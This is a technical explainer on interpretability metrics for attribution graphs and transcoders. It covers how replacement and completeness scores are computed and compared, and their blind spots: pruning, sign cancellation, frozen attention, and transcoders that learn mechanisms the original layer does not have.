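Zhuo and colleagues average only over features and the output, because a token or an error node has no input to explain. A program can easily include the other nodes by accident. If it computes $f_v$ as one minus the share of input that comes from errors, token and error nodes each get a perfect $f_v$ of 1, because their rows are all zeros. Error nodes would then raise the graph's score.

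The token and error nodes always have a total influence of 1, so this adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the completeness score. The worked graph's completeness rises from 0.77 to $2.625/3.1 \approx 0.85$, while its replacement score does not change. The inflation is largest in graphs with short paths, where the extra 1 is a bigger part of the total.

We can sometimes infer from a graph's two scores which nodes were included in the average. For one CLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, so by the relation above the denominator is $0.39/0.20 = 1.95$. If that denominator included the token and error nodes, the average walk would be only 0.95 steps long, which is impossible because every walk takes at least one step. Rounding in the reported scores could raise the average to slightly above one step, but nearly every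 walk would then have to go straight from the output to a token or error node. Ameisen and colleagues therefore almost certainly exclude these nodes, assuming they computed both scores on the same version of the graph.

The open-source circuit-tracer library, by Hanna and colleagues, has its own code for influence and pruning. Its completeness scores are comparable with those of Zhuo and colleagues only if both average over the same nodes, because the choice of nodes can change a score by more than the difference between two good transcoders.

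### When positive and negative paths cancel

Taking absolute values treats a path that suppresses a node like one that excites it. In the worked graph, E's direct edge to F2 is −1. E also supplies three quarters of F1's input, and F1 contributes 2 to F2, so E contributes +1.5 through F1. The two effects mostly cancel, leaving +0.5 of F2's input of 2, or 25%. With absolute values they add, and E's share is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

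Dropping the signs also affects the replacement score. Y's total input is 10, with a net 3 from E and 7 from the error nodes. If the score kept the signs, it would be 0.30 instead of 0.525.

Cancellation can almost entirely hide a failure. Suppose an output receives +10 from one feature, −10 from another and 2 from an error node. Its net input comes wholly from the error node, yet 91% of its unsigned input comes from features. Cancellation can also make a score too low, because two error nodes that cancel each other still both add to the unsigned error.

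Keeping the signs can produce shares that don't work as fractions. If a node's inputs are +10 and −9, their signed shares of the net input are 10 and −9, and if the net input is zero, the shares are undefined. Suppressing paths are also part of the computation, because removing one changes the result. Ameisen and colleagues tested unsigned influence by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how far the model's output distribution moved. Influence predicted the size of the change better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. The test measured only how far the output moved, so it could not show whether influence predicts which way a feature pushes the answer.

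Ameisen and colleagues also mention the option of setting negative weights to zero before normalising. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a version of this to trace how an image model arrives at an abstract concept. This version gives the output a value of 1 and passes it backwards along positive edges only, in proportion to their weights, stopping at any node with no positive input. On the worked graph, dropping the negative edge lowers the replacement score from 0.525 to 0.45 and completeness from 0.77 to 0.75. The scores fall because the dropped edge came from a token, and they would have risen if it had come from an error node.

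Measurements on ordinary model components suggest that cancellation is very common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied 18 language models without transcoders, breaking each prediction into contributions from individual neurons and attention channels. In the median model, the contributions against the predicted token totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour. In a 12-layer model, accounting for 90% of a prediction took 53 components when measured against the net total, 11,974 against the total of the positive contributions, and 23,971 against the absolute total. Similarly, about a dozen upstream components account for 90% of a neuron's net input, but it takes many thousands to account for 90% of its absolute input.

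Transcoder features are much sparser than neurons, so they may cancel less, and Oskin's counts don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. But the results suggest that an unsigned ranking can pick out the wrong nodes. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest signed contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits. For the 16 with the largest absolute contributions, the ratio was 2.9, since some of those had been lowering the predicted token's logit. Oskin also notes that signed contributions along different paths add, so their sum is well defined, and suggests ranking components by that sum.

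### Pruned nodes count as errors

Pruning uses the same influence values. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total. Hanna and Ameisen use the same two thresholds, but save memory by first limiting the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

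A feature that is no longer in the graph explains nothing to the reader, so Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. Suppose someone prunes F1 from the worked graph. F2 now takes only 0.25 of its input from non-error nodes, and Y takes 0.6. The only remaining route from the token runs through F2, so the replacement score is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, down from 0.525. Completeness is

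$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.6}{0.6 + 1} \approx 0.47$$

down from 0.77. The transcoder is exactly as good as before, and the whole drop comes from leaving out one feature.

Ameisen and colleagues published the completeness scores of one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, at four levels of pruning:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
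| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes contribute most to completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. A pruned graph's score therefore means little without its node count, and comparing it with another transcoder's unpruned score would be a mistake.

The same rule applies when people choose the nodes by hand. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph had 1,182 features after pruning. Their software sorted 458 of these into eight labelled groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and counted only grouped features as explained. The result scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A hand-annotated version, with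 21 features in five groups, scored 0.70 and 0.30.

The hand-made version's replacement score is a little over half that of the automatic one. But when Birardi and Paulo used the groups to change the model's answers, the two did about equally well. They took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, turned down the features for each state and turned up the ones for Texas. The answer switched to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the hand-picked Texas features. Random features never switched the answer to Austin. A low score after pruning shows that much of the computation is missing from the graph, but the few features that remain may still be the ones that control the answer.

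The diagrams printed in papers are usually even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score theirs, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as the features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. A score printed next to such a diagram usually belongs to the larger graph it was drawn from.

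## What do published scores show, and what can a high score hide?

Few papers publish replacement and completeness scores, and those that do use different models, transcoders and prompts. The table lists the main figures, with a dash where the paper's text gives no exact value.

| Source | Model | Substitute for the MLPs | L0 (whole model) | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
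| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 88 | 1 example | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| | same | PLTs, 10 million features | – | same example | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | – | – | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| | same | CLT, JumpReLU | 452 | same 100 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
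| | same | CLT, Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | same 100 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| | same | CLT, Per-Layer TopK | 360 | same 100 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | PLTs | – | up to 200 per model | 0.40 to 0.66 (medians) | – |

The two rows from Ameisen and colleagues each describe a single graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from patent-office letters that the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also plotted average scores over 260 prompts from the Pile. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved those averages more than any other change, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

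Per-Layer TopK is a CLT, not a PLT. It activates ten features at each of the model's 36 layers, whereas Cross-Layer TopK can spread the same total of 360 unevenly across layers.

### Why PLTs and CLTs differ on one score and not the other

Anthropic's CLT and PLTs differ by 0.24 in replacement score but only 0.02 in completeness score. In the random walk, 20% of steps in the CLT graph and 22% in the PLT graph hit an error node. The replacement scores differ more because the average walk takes about 2.9 steps in the PLT graph and 1.95 in the CLT graph, so the PLT walk has more chances to hit an error.

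If the PLT walks were as short as the CLT's, their replacement score would be about $1 - 0.22 \times 1.95 \approx 0.57$. That is most of the way from 0.37 to the CLT's 0.61, so the gap comes mainly from the number of steps. CLT walks are short by design because each feature can write to many layers at once. This raises the replacement score whether or not the original model's computation follows the same short paths.

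### Which scores are comparable

The cleanest comparison in the table is between Cross-Layer TopK and Per-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues trained on the same model with the same settings and L0, and scored on the same 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness. Its FVU was only slightly lower, at 27.07% against 27.64%, but most of the improvement was in the early and middle layers. In layers 15 to 19, where Per-Layer TopK leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained, Cross-Layer TopK lowered FVU by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

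The other two rows for Qwen3-8B-Base are harder to interpret because L0 changes too. The JumpReLU CLT has the worst FVU of the four, 32.17%, yet ranks second on replacement. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which give influence more paths through features.

Cross-Layer BatchTopK doesn't fit that explanation so well. It uses 20% fewer features than Per-Layer TopK and has a higher FVU, 29.04%, but the two have the same replacement score. Neither L0 nor FVU ranks the four CLTs in the same order as replacement score does. Another possibility is that the score depends on which layers the features are in. JumpReLU, Cross-Layer BatchTopK and Cross-Layer TopK can all move features to the difficult middle layers, but Per-Layer TopK cannot. Distinguishing between the explanations would require a JumpReLU CLT with an L0 of 360.

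Comparisons between papers are much weaker. The best Qwen CLT and Anthropic's CLT have nearly the same replacement score (0.617 and 0.61), but their completeness scores are 0.90 and 0.80. These scores imply that walks in the Qwen graphs hit errors half as often per step but take twice as many steps, about 3.9 on average, so they hit errors about equally often overall. (This is approximate because the Qwen scores are averages over prompts.) Qwen3-8B also has twice as many layers as Anthropic's research model, which allows longer paths. Since the Qwen CLT uses four times as many active features per token, the similar replacement scores don't show that the two methods work equally well.

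Shabalin and Piotrowski's figures come closest to allowing a fair comparison across papers. Their PLTs for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model have a median replacement score of 0.49, while Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for a model of the same size score 0.58 to 0.62. Both groups filtered their prompts in nearly the same way. CLTs again score higher, but the gap is about half as large as in Anthropic's example. Some of it could come from differences in L0 and text source, and from comparing medians with means.

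The median replacement score for the Gemma 3 family falls as the models grow, from 0.62 at 1 billion parameters to 0.56 at 4 billion, 0.50 at 12 billion and 0.49 at 27 billion. One reason may be that the transcoders have the same width at every model size, while the MLPs they replace get larger. Larger models also have more layers, so a walk through the graph has more places to reach an error node. A score of 0.8 on GPT-2 and 0.5 on a 27-billion-parameter model could therefore come from equally good training methods.

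### Easier prompts

When the next token has already appeared in the prompt, an attention head can copy it. The attribution graph then has a strong edge directly from the earlier token to the output. That edge doesn't pass through a transcoder, so it adds no transcoder error. A test set with many such prompts would give even poor transcoders high scores.

Zhuo and colleagues tried to remove easy cases by keeping a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly, the token was rare in the training text (fewer than one token in 10,000), it had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and the cross-entropy was above 0.2. The last condition means the model gave the token a probability below about 82%, close to the 80% limit that Ameisen and colleagues used for next-token agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied almost the same conditions to texts of 8 to 20 tokens.

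Draye and colleagues don't describe their prompts. Their example graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77. They say their CLTs reach 0.8 and 0.95 "at low sparsity levels", which could mean few active features or many. Their CLTs may well be good, but the scores alone can't show that they are better than Zhuo and colleagues'.

Graphs also take a lot of compute, so the samples are small. Anthropic's averages cover 260 prompts taken from ordinary text, the most that any of these papers used for one model. A researcher cannot infer from an average over such prompts how well the method will work on a particular unusual one.

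### More active features, up to every neuron

When a transcoder activates more features, the error nodes account for less of the computation and both scores tend to rise, but the reader has more nodes to interpret.

A graph can have a perfect replacement score and explain almost nothing if it only restates the model's computation. For example, if a researcher uses all of the MLP's own neurons as the features, their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so no error remains and the score is 1.0. But a graph for Gemma 3 4B would then have 10,240 neurons at each of 34 layers, or about 348,000 nodes per prompt token, many of them polysemantic.

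Comparing neurons with transcoders is therefore fair only at the same L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this on 30 short prompts from the Pile, varying how many units were active per token. They built neuron graphs by keeping only the strongest neuron activations and attributing through them with a rule called RelP. At 10 to 100 active units per token, the range they consider practical, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders (which use JumpReLU) scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The main advantage of transcoders in this comparison is that they can reach a given score with fewer active units than neurons.

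This result is a little surprising given the earlier finding that neurons with a small trained correction beat transcoders on KL divergence. But KL divergence compares final predictions, while the replacement score measures how much of one prompt's graph comes from errors. The neuron graphs also use the neurons' raw activations, so the two tests may not have used quite the same substitute.

Neuron graphs can be useful despite their lower scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's CLT case studies with neurons and finds similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to look for signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, which can become apologetic and frustrated when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. From the graph, they selected 41 neurons that seemed related to emotion. Reversing and strengthening what these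 neurons write to the residual stream cut the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%, without changing the model's scores on two standard benchmarks.

### Features with the wrong label

Both scores count a feature as explained even if nobody understands it or researchers have misunderstood it. Ameisen and colleagues say that a major source of error is the gap between their interpretations of features and what the features represent. The interpretations are typically too coarse to explain exactly when a feature activates.

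Addition is the clearest test of feature labels, because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from text examples alone. For example, they mistook a feature that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. The wrong label would not change the edges or scores, but it would give a wrong explanation of how the model adds.

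Labels can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no "say 'during'" feature was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT can therefore have higher scores and still be harder to describe, since a reader has to group many narrow features by hand.

### Frozen attention

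Attribution graphs take the attention patterns on a prompt as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to particular tokens. This omission never appears as an error and can't lower either score.

In one of their simplest examples, Ameisen and colleagues study how their research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence in it. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend.

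In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the whole explanation, which is that the model has to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that came after it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and researchers had already worked out how they operate in small models with attention layers but no MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues say that missing this step might even count as a move backwards from the older methods.

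A small model with no MLPs would get a replacement score of 1.0 on every prompt. It has no MLP outputs for a transcoder to approximate, so its graph has no error nodes and every walk ends at a token. But the graph contains only edges from tokens to outputs, and it leaves out the model's most interesting computation.

An attribution graph can leave out how a model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" shows a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and a direct path from the letter itself, but not how the model knew that 1945 was right. They investigated by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial role.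 They think the features help the final position attend to the correct option, but they describe much of this account as conjecture. The model might instead tag each letter and its answer with a shared marker and use the marker to find the letter.

Neither example would pass the prompt filters that Zhuo and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski used, because "Sally" and "B" both appear earlier in the prompt. The filters remove copying because it is too easy, but they also remove some of the prompts on which frozen attention hides the most, so the published averages underrepresent this problem. Checking a graph by changing its features might not reveal the problem either, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed in those experiments.

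### Attempts to explain attention

Ignoring normalisation, the strength with which a head attends from one position to another, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, is

$$s = h_q^{T} M\, h_k$$

where $h_q$ is the stream at the position doing the attending, $h_k$ is the stream at the position it may attend to, and $M$ is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of features, $s$ splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair such as "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt" would then explain why the head looks at "Sally".

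The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. With 100 features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case no single head's pairs fully explain it. Ameisen and colleagues outlined this approach and its problems. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs.

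Another approach replaces the attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into simpler units called Lorsa heads, and recovers several kinds of head that researchers had already identified. It ranks the heads by their effect on the answer to a prompt, multiplying each head's output by the gradient of the predicted token's logit. This ranking doesn't measure how much of the answer remains unexplained, so it gives no equivalent of the replacement score.

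A more radical option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues the training of GPT-2 so that most of its attention connections are exactly zero. In one example, five attention heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. On average, reaching 90% took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

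This experiment also gives the best evidence that the replacement score does not measure how well attention is explained. The CLTs trained on the sparse model and on the original GPT-2 both scored above 0.8, although attention was far simpler to explain in the sparse model. The score does not reflect this difference because it covers only what replaces the MLPs. A score that included attention would have to treat unexplained attention as an error. Draye and colleagues list adding attention to their graphs as future work, and all the scores in the table come from the older kind of graph, which leaves it out.

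### Features that stay off

Scores also don't penalize a graph for omitting inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph leaves them out by default.

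Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one of the two. This works when there is an obvious second prompt. Otherwise, the candidates are the tens of millions of inactive features.

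### A graph made almost entirely of errors

In the garbled request for malware, features related to refusal were active where Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply began. A good graph would have traced them back to the words that revealed what was being asked, but the path ended at the error nodes that filled the garbled part of the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues think that the CLT failed because the prompt is so unlike its training text. A CLT that scores well on ordinary text may therefore do badly on the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

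Here the error nodes are useful because they give the reader a reason not to trust an explanation of the refusal. A graph dominated by errors is clearly incomplete, but one with few errors may also lack the decisive step. A low-scoring graph can still be informative. The hand-annotated Dallas graph that Birardi and Paulo used as a reference point scored only 0.30 on replacement, yet it contained features that controlled the answer.

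Influence is a share of edge weights, and error nodes with a small share can still carry something the model can't do without. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in an earlier kind of feature circuit, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

### Guides, not targets

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track progress in training transcoders and to find prompts on which the method performs poorly. They write that they don't treat the scores as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". The scores suit both uses because a rise at the same L0 on the same prompts means that errors carry less of the influence, and a very low score on one prompt is a reason to examine its error nodes.

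Zhuo and colleagues take their higher scores as a sign of better circuit-level interpretability. Their result shows that features carry more of the influence in their graphs, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether people understand the graphs better or whether the paths match the original model's.

Training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score could raise it by shortening paths, or by making large positive and negative feature contributions cancel, without capturing any more of the model's computation. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the score directly and got unstable, noisy results, so their library minimises reconstruction error instead.

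## Can a transcoder match a layer's output by a different mechanism?

Bubble sort goes through a list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until no swaps are needed. Selection sort finds the smallest item, swaps it into first place, and does the same with the rest of the list. Both methods sort every list correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

Transcoders raise the same problem, because their training rewards only the right output vector. The problem is also harder for transcoders, because one that matches a layer's output perfectly on a finite amount of text could still compute a different function, as well as use different steps.

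Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how easily such alternatives arise. They hand-coded transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, ..., 10, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each algorithm, and all 600 models were more than 96% accurate.

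*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network whose four units feed back into one another with a chain that only passes signals forward. After a fixed delay, the two networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. Trials that only set the input and read the output can't tell them apart, however many are run, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

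He and colleagues also prove a general rule. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial, in the best available experiment, that separates the true mechanism from the closest one for which a given claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of $\alpha$ takes on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

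trials. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.1$, that is 30 trials. If two mechanisms give the same outputs on a set of texts, an experiment that only compares outputs on those texts has a $D^*$ of zero for any claim that is true of one and false of the other.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use *behavioural faithfulness* for matching a model's outputs and *explanatory faithfulness* for what Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely its computations from input to output through its learned representations. Explanatory faithfulness measures how closely a researcher's explanation matches that one.

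Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition is looser than this description. It requires the explanation's intermediate activations to closely match the model's at each layer, on some distribution of data. Transcoders with a low error at every layer would meet that condition on their training text, however they compute a layer's output from its input. Later in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure of the explanation to match the model's at each stage.

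Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to trust an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, provided that interventions on those activations also have the expected effects. They draw on an argument from philosophers of science that a theory's success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. But this argument depends on the predictions being new. We would expect a transcoder trained to predict an MLP's outputs to predict them on similar text, so its success there is much weaker evidence than success on unusual text or under interventions.

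Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that researchers judge a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) by whether its outputs match the original model's. Such a match in behaviour supports only conclusions about the original model that behaviour can distinguish. The paper compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in place of another species on the assumption that the two are similar.

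This objection understates what CLTs have to match, since training compares them with the original model at every layer, not just at the final output. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that interventions give better evidence. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and put a "California" feature in its place, the model gave the capital as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The original model produced this answer, so a transcoder that badly misrepresented its computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But the features still come from the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions reduce the problem without removing it.

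### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these had an average of 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

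They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that, when a researcher changes their values, behave like an algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but no network in the main experiments had only one circuit explanation.

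XOR is easy to explain in many ways because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training. Language models give more varied data, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar effect in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with values from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the preference.

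Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found for one group of tokens also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, their tests detected the difference.

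Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so their 45,500 explanations of XOR overstate the number of distinct algorithms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) likewise separates ordinary non-uniqueness, where two faithful circuits merely differ, from a strong form, where they share few connections.

A transcoder is also a separately trained network, and separately trained networks can differ internally even when they perform equally well. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence has an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

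### The absolute-value layer

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary experiments, gives a simple case of a transcoder learning a mechanism that the original layer doesn't have. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate compute exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

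Olah first trained a transcoder on random inputs, in which each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. It learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made a small share of the inputs, 5%, copies of one point, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$y = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

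Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3 at $x = p$, so the ReLU gives 1 and the output is exactly $p$. The transcoder needs one active feature to do this, while the true layer needs three neurons. At $x = (1,0,0,\ldots)$, the dot product is 1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the feature outputs zero, but the true layer outputs $(1,0,0,\ldots)$.

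The whole transcoder can still give the correct output for that second input, because it also keeps a feature for each of the three coordinates. In Olah's experiment, training rotated these features so that they no longer activated on $p$. For inputs with no negative coordinates, a hand-made version uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$ for the first coordinate and the equivalent for the other two.

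| First three coordinates of the input | True output | Datapoint feature alone | Datapoint feature plus rotated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

This transcoder is correct on $p$ and on single coordinates, but incorrect when several coordinates are active together in an unfamiliar combination. The original layer never makes these errors because it handles each coordinate separately.

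The problem would barely show up in FVU. Suppose that 5% of inputs are copies of $p$. In the rest, which are random, each coordinate is non-zero 5% of the time, with a random value between 0 and 1. Two or more of the first three coordinates are then non-zero on fewer than 1% of the random inputs, and the hand-made transcoder's FVU on those three coordinates is about 0.5%.

### Why repetition and sparsity produce it together

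The true neurons reconstruct $p$ perfectly, so adding a datapoint feature can't reduce reconstruction error, but it can reduce the sparsity penalty. In the example above, $p$ makes up 5% of the inputs but accounts for about half of the true neurons' activations on the first three coordinates, because it activates three neurons. Using one feature for $p$ instead of three lowers L0 on those coordinates by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.19.

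Both conditions are necessary, because using fewer features on an input saves little if the input rarely occurs and nothing if there is no sparsity penalty. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. This makes sense because the total saving is the number of times $p$ occurs multiplied by the penalty avoided each time.

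Olah detected these features with a score that compares a feature's output along $p$ with its largest output on any one of the three coordinates. The datapoint feature above outputs $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ along $p$ and 1 on each coordinate, so it scores 0.73. A true neuron outputs 0.58 along $p$ and 1 on its own coordinate, so it scores zero. Researchers must know $p$ in advance to compute the score, and they don't know it for a language model trained on billions of tokens.

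Ordinary text often repeats passages, such as software licences and stock phrases like the patent-office sentence in Anthropic's example graph. A transcoder could learn a feature for such a phrase even if the MLP processes it with general-purpose neurons. However, language models very likely memorise some phrases themselves, and for those phrases such a feature would be faithful. Researchers can't tell which is the case by looking at the feature. They would have to change the phrase slightly and check whether the original MLP responds as the feature predicts.

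Some evidence suggests that real transcoders have this problem too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that in Gemma 3 4B, features that don't line up with individual neurons contribute little to matching the MLP's local derivatives. In the toy model, Olah found that penalising differences in local derivatives removed the datapoint feature but left some of the other features slightly rotated.

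### Does matching every layer rule this out?

Olah also gives the main reason to think that a transcoder's computation can't differ too much from the layer's. Each transcoder has to map a layer's true input to its true output in a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different computation. As an analogy, he suggests that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm.

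Comparing intermediate states makes a test much stricter, but the test still needs inputs on which the states differ. For the two sorting methods, the list 3, 2, 1 is such an input. Bubble sort takes it through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before reaching 1, 2, 3, whereas selection sort gets there in one swap. The list 3, 1, 2 doesn't distinguish the methods, because both take it through 1, 3, 2 to 1, 2, 3.

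Sun and Toneva's results suggest that intermediate states reveal a lot about the algorithm. They scored pairs of algorithms from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to use the hidden states to tell their models apart. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Having to predict a layer's output from its input also seems to help a transcoder recover the layer's mechanism. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where the MLP's output is by design a sparse sum of known vectors, a transcoder recovered those vectors better than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher.

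However, Olah's toy model has only one layer, so his transcoder was already matching the true activations after every layer when it learned the datapoint feature. More data would not always help either. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the formula

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - 1$$

gives exactly $|x|$, so no amount of data from that range could distinguish it from the true layer. At $x = 2$ it gives 3 instead of 2. Here sparsity favours the true mechanism, because the alternative needs two active features for positive $x$ and the true layer needs one. A sparsity penalty favours whichever mechanism uses fewer features on the training data, and that may or may not be the right one.

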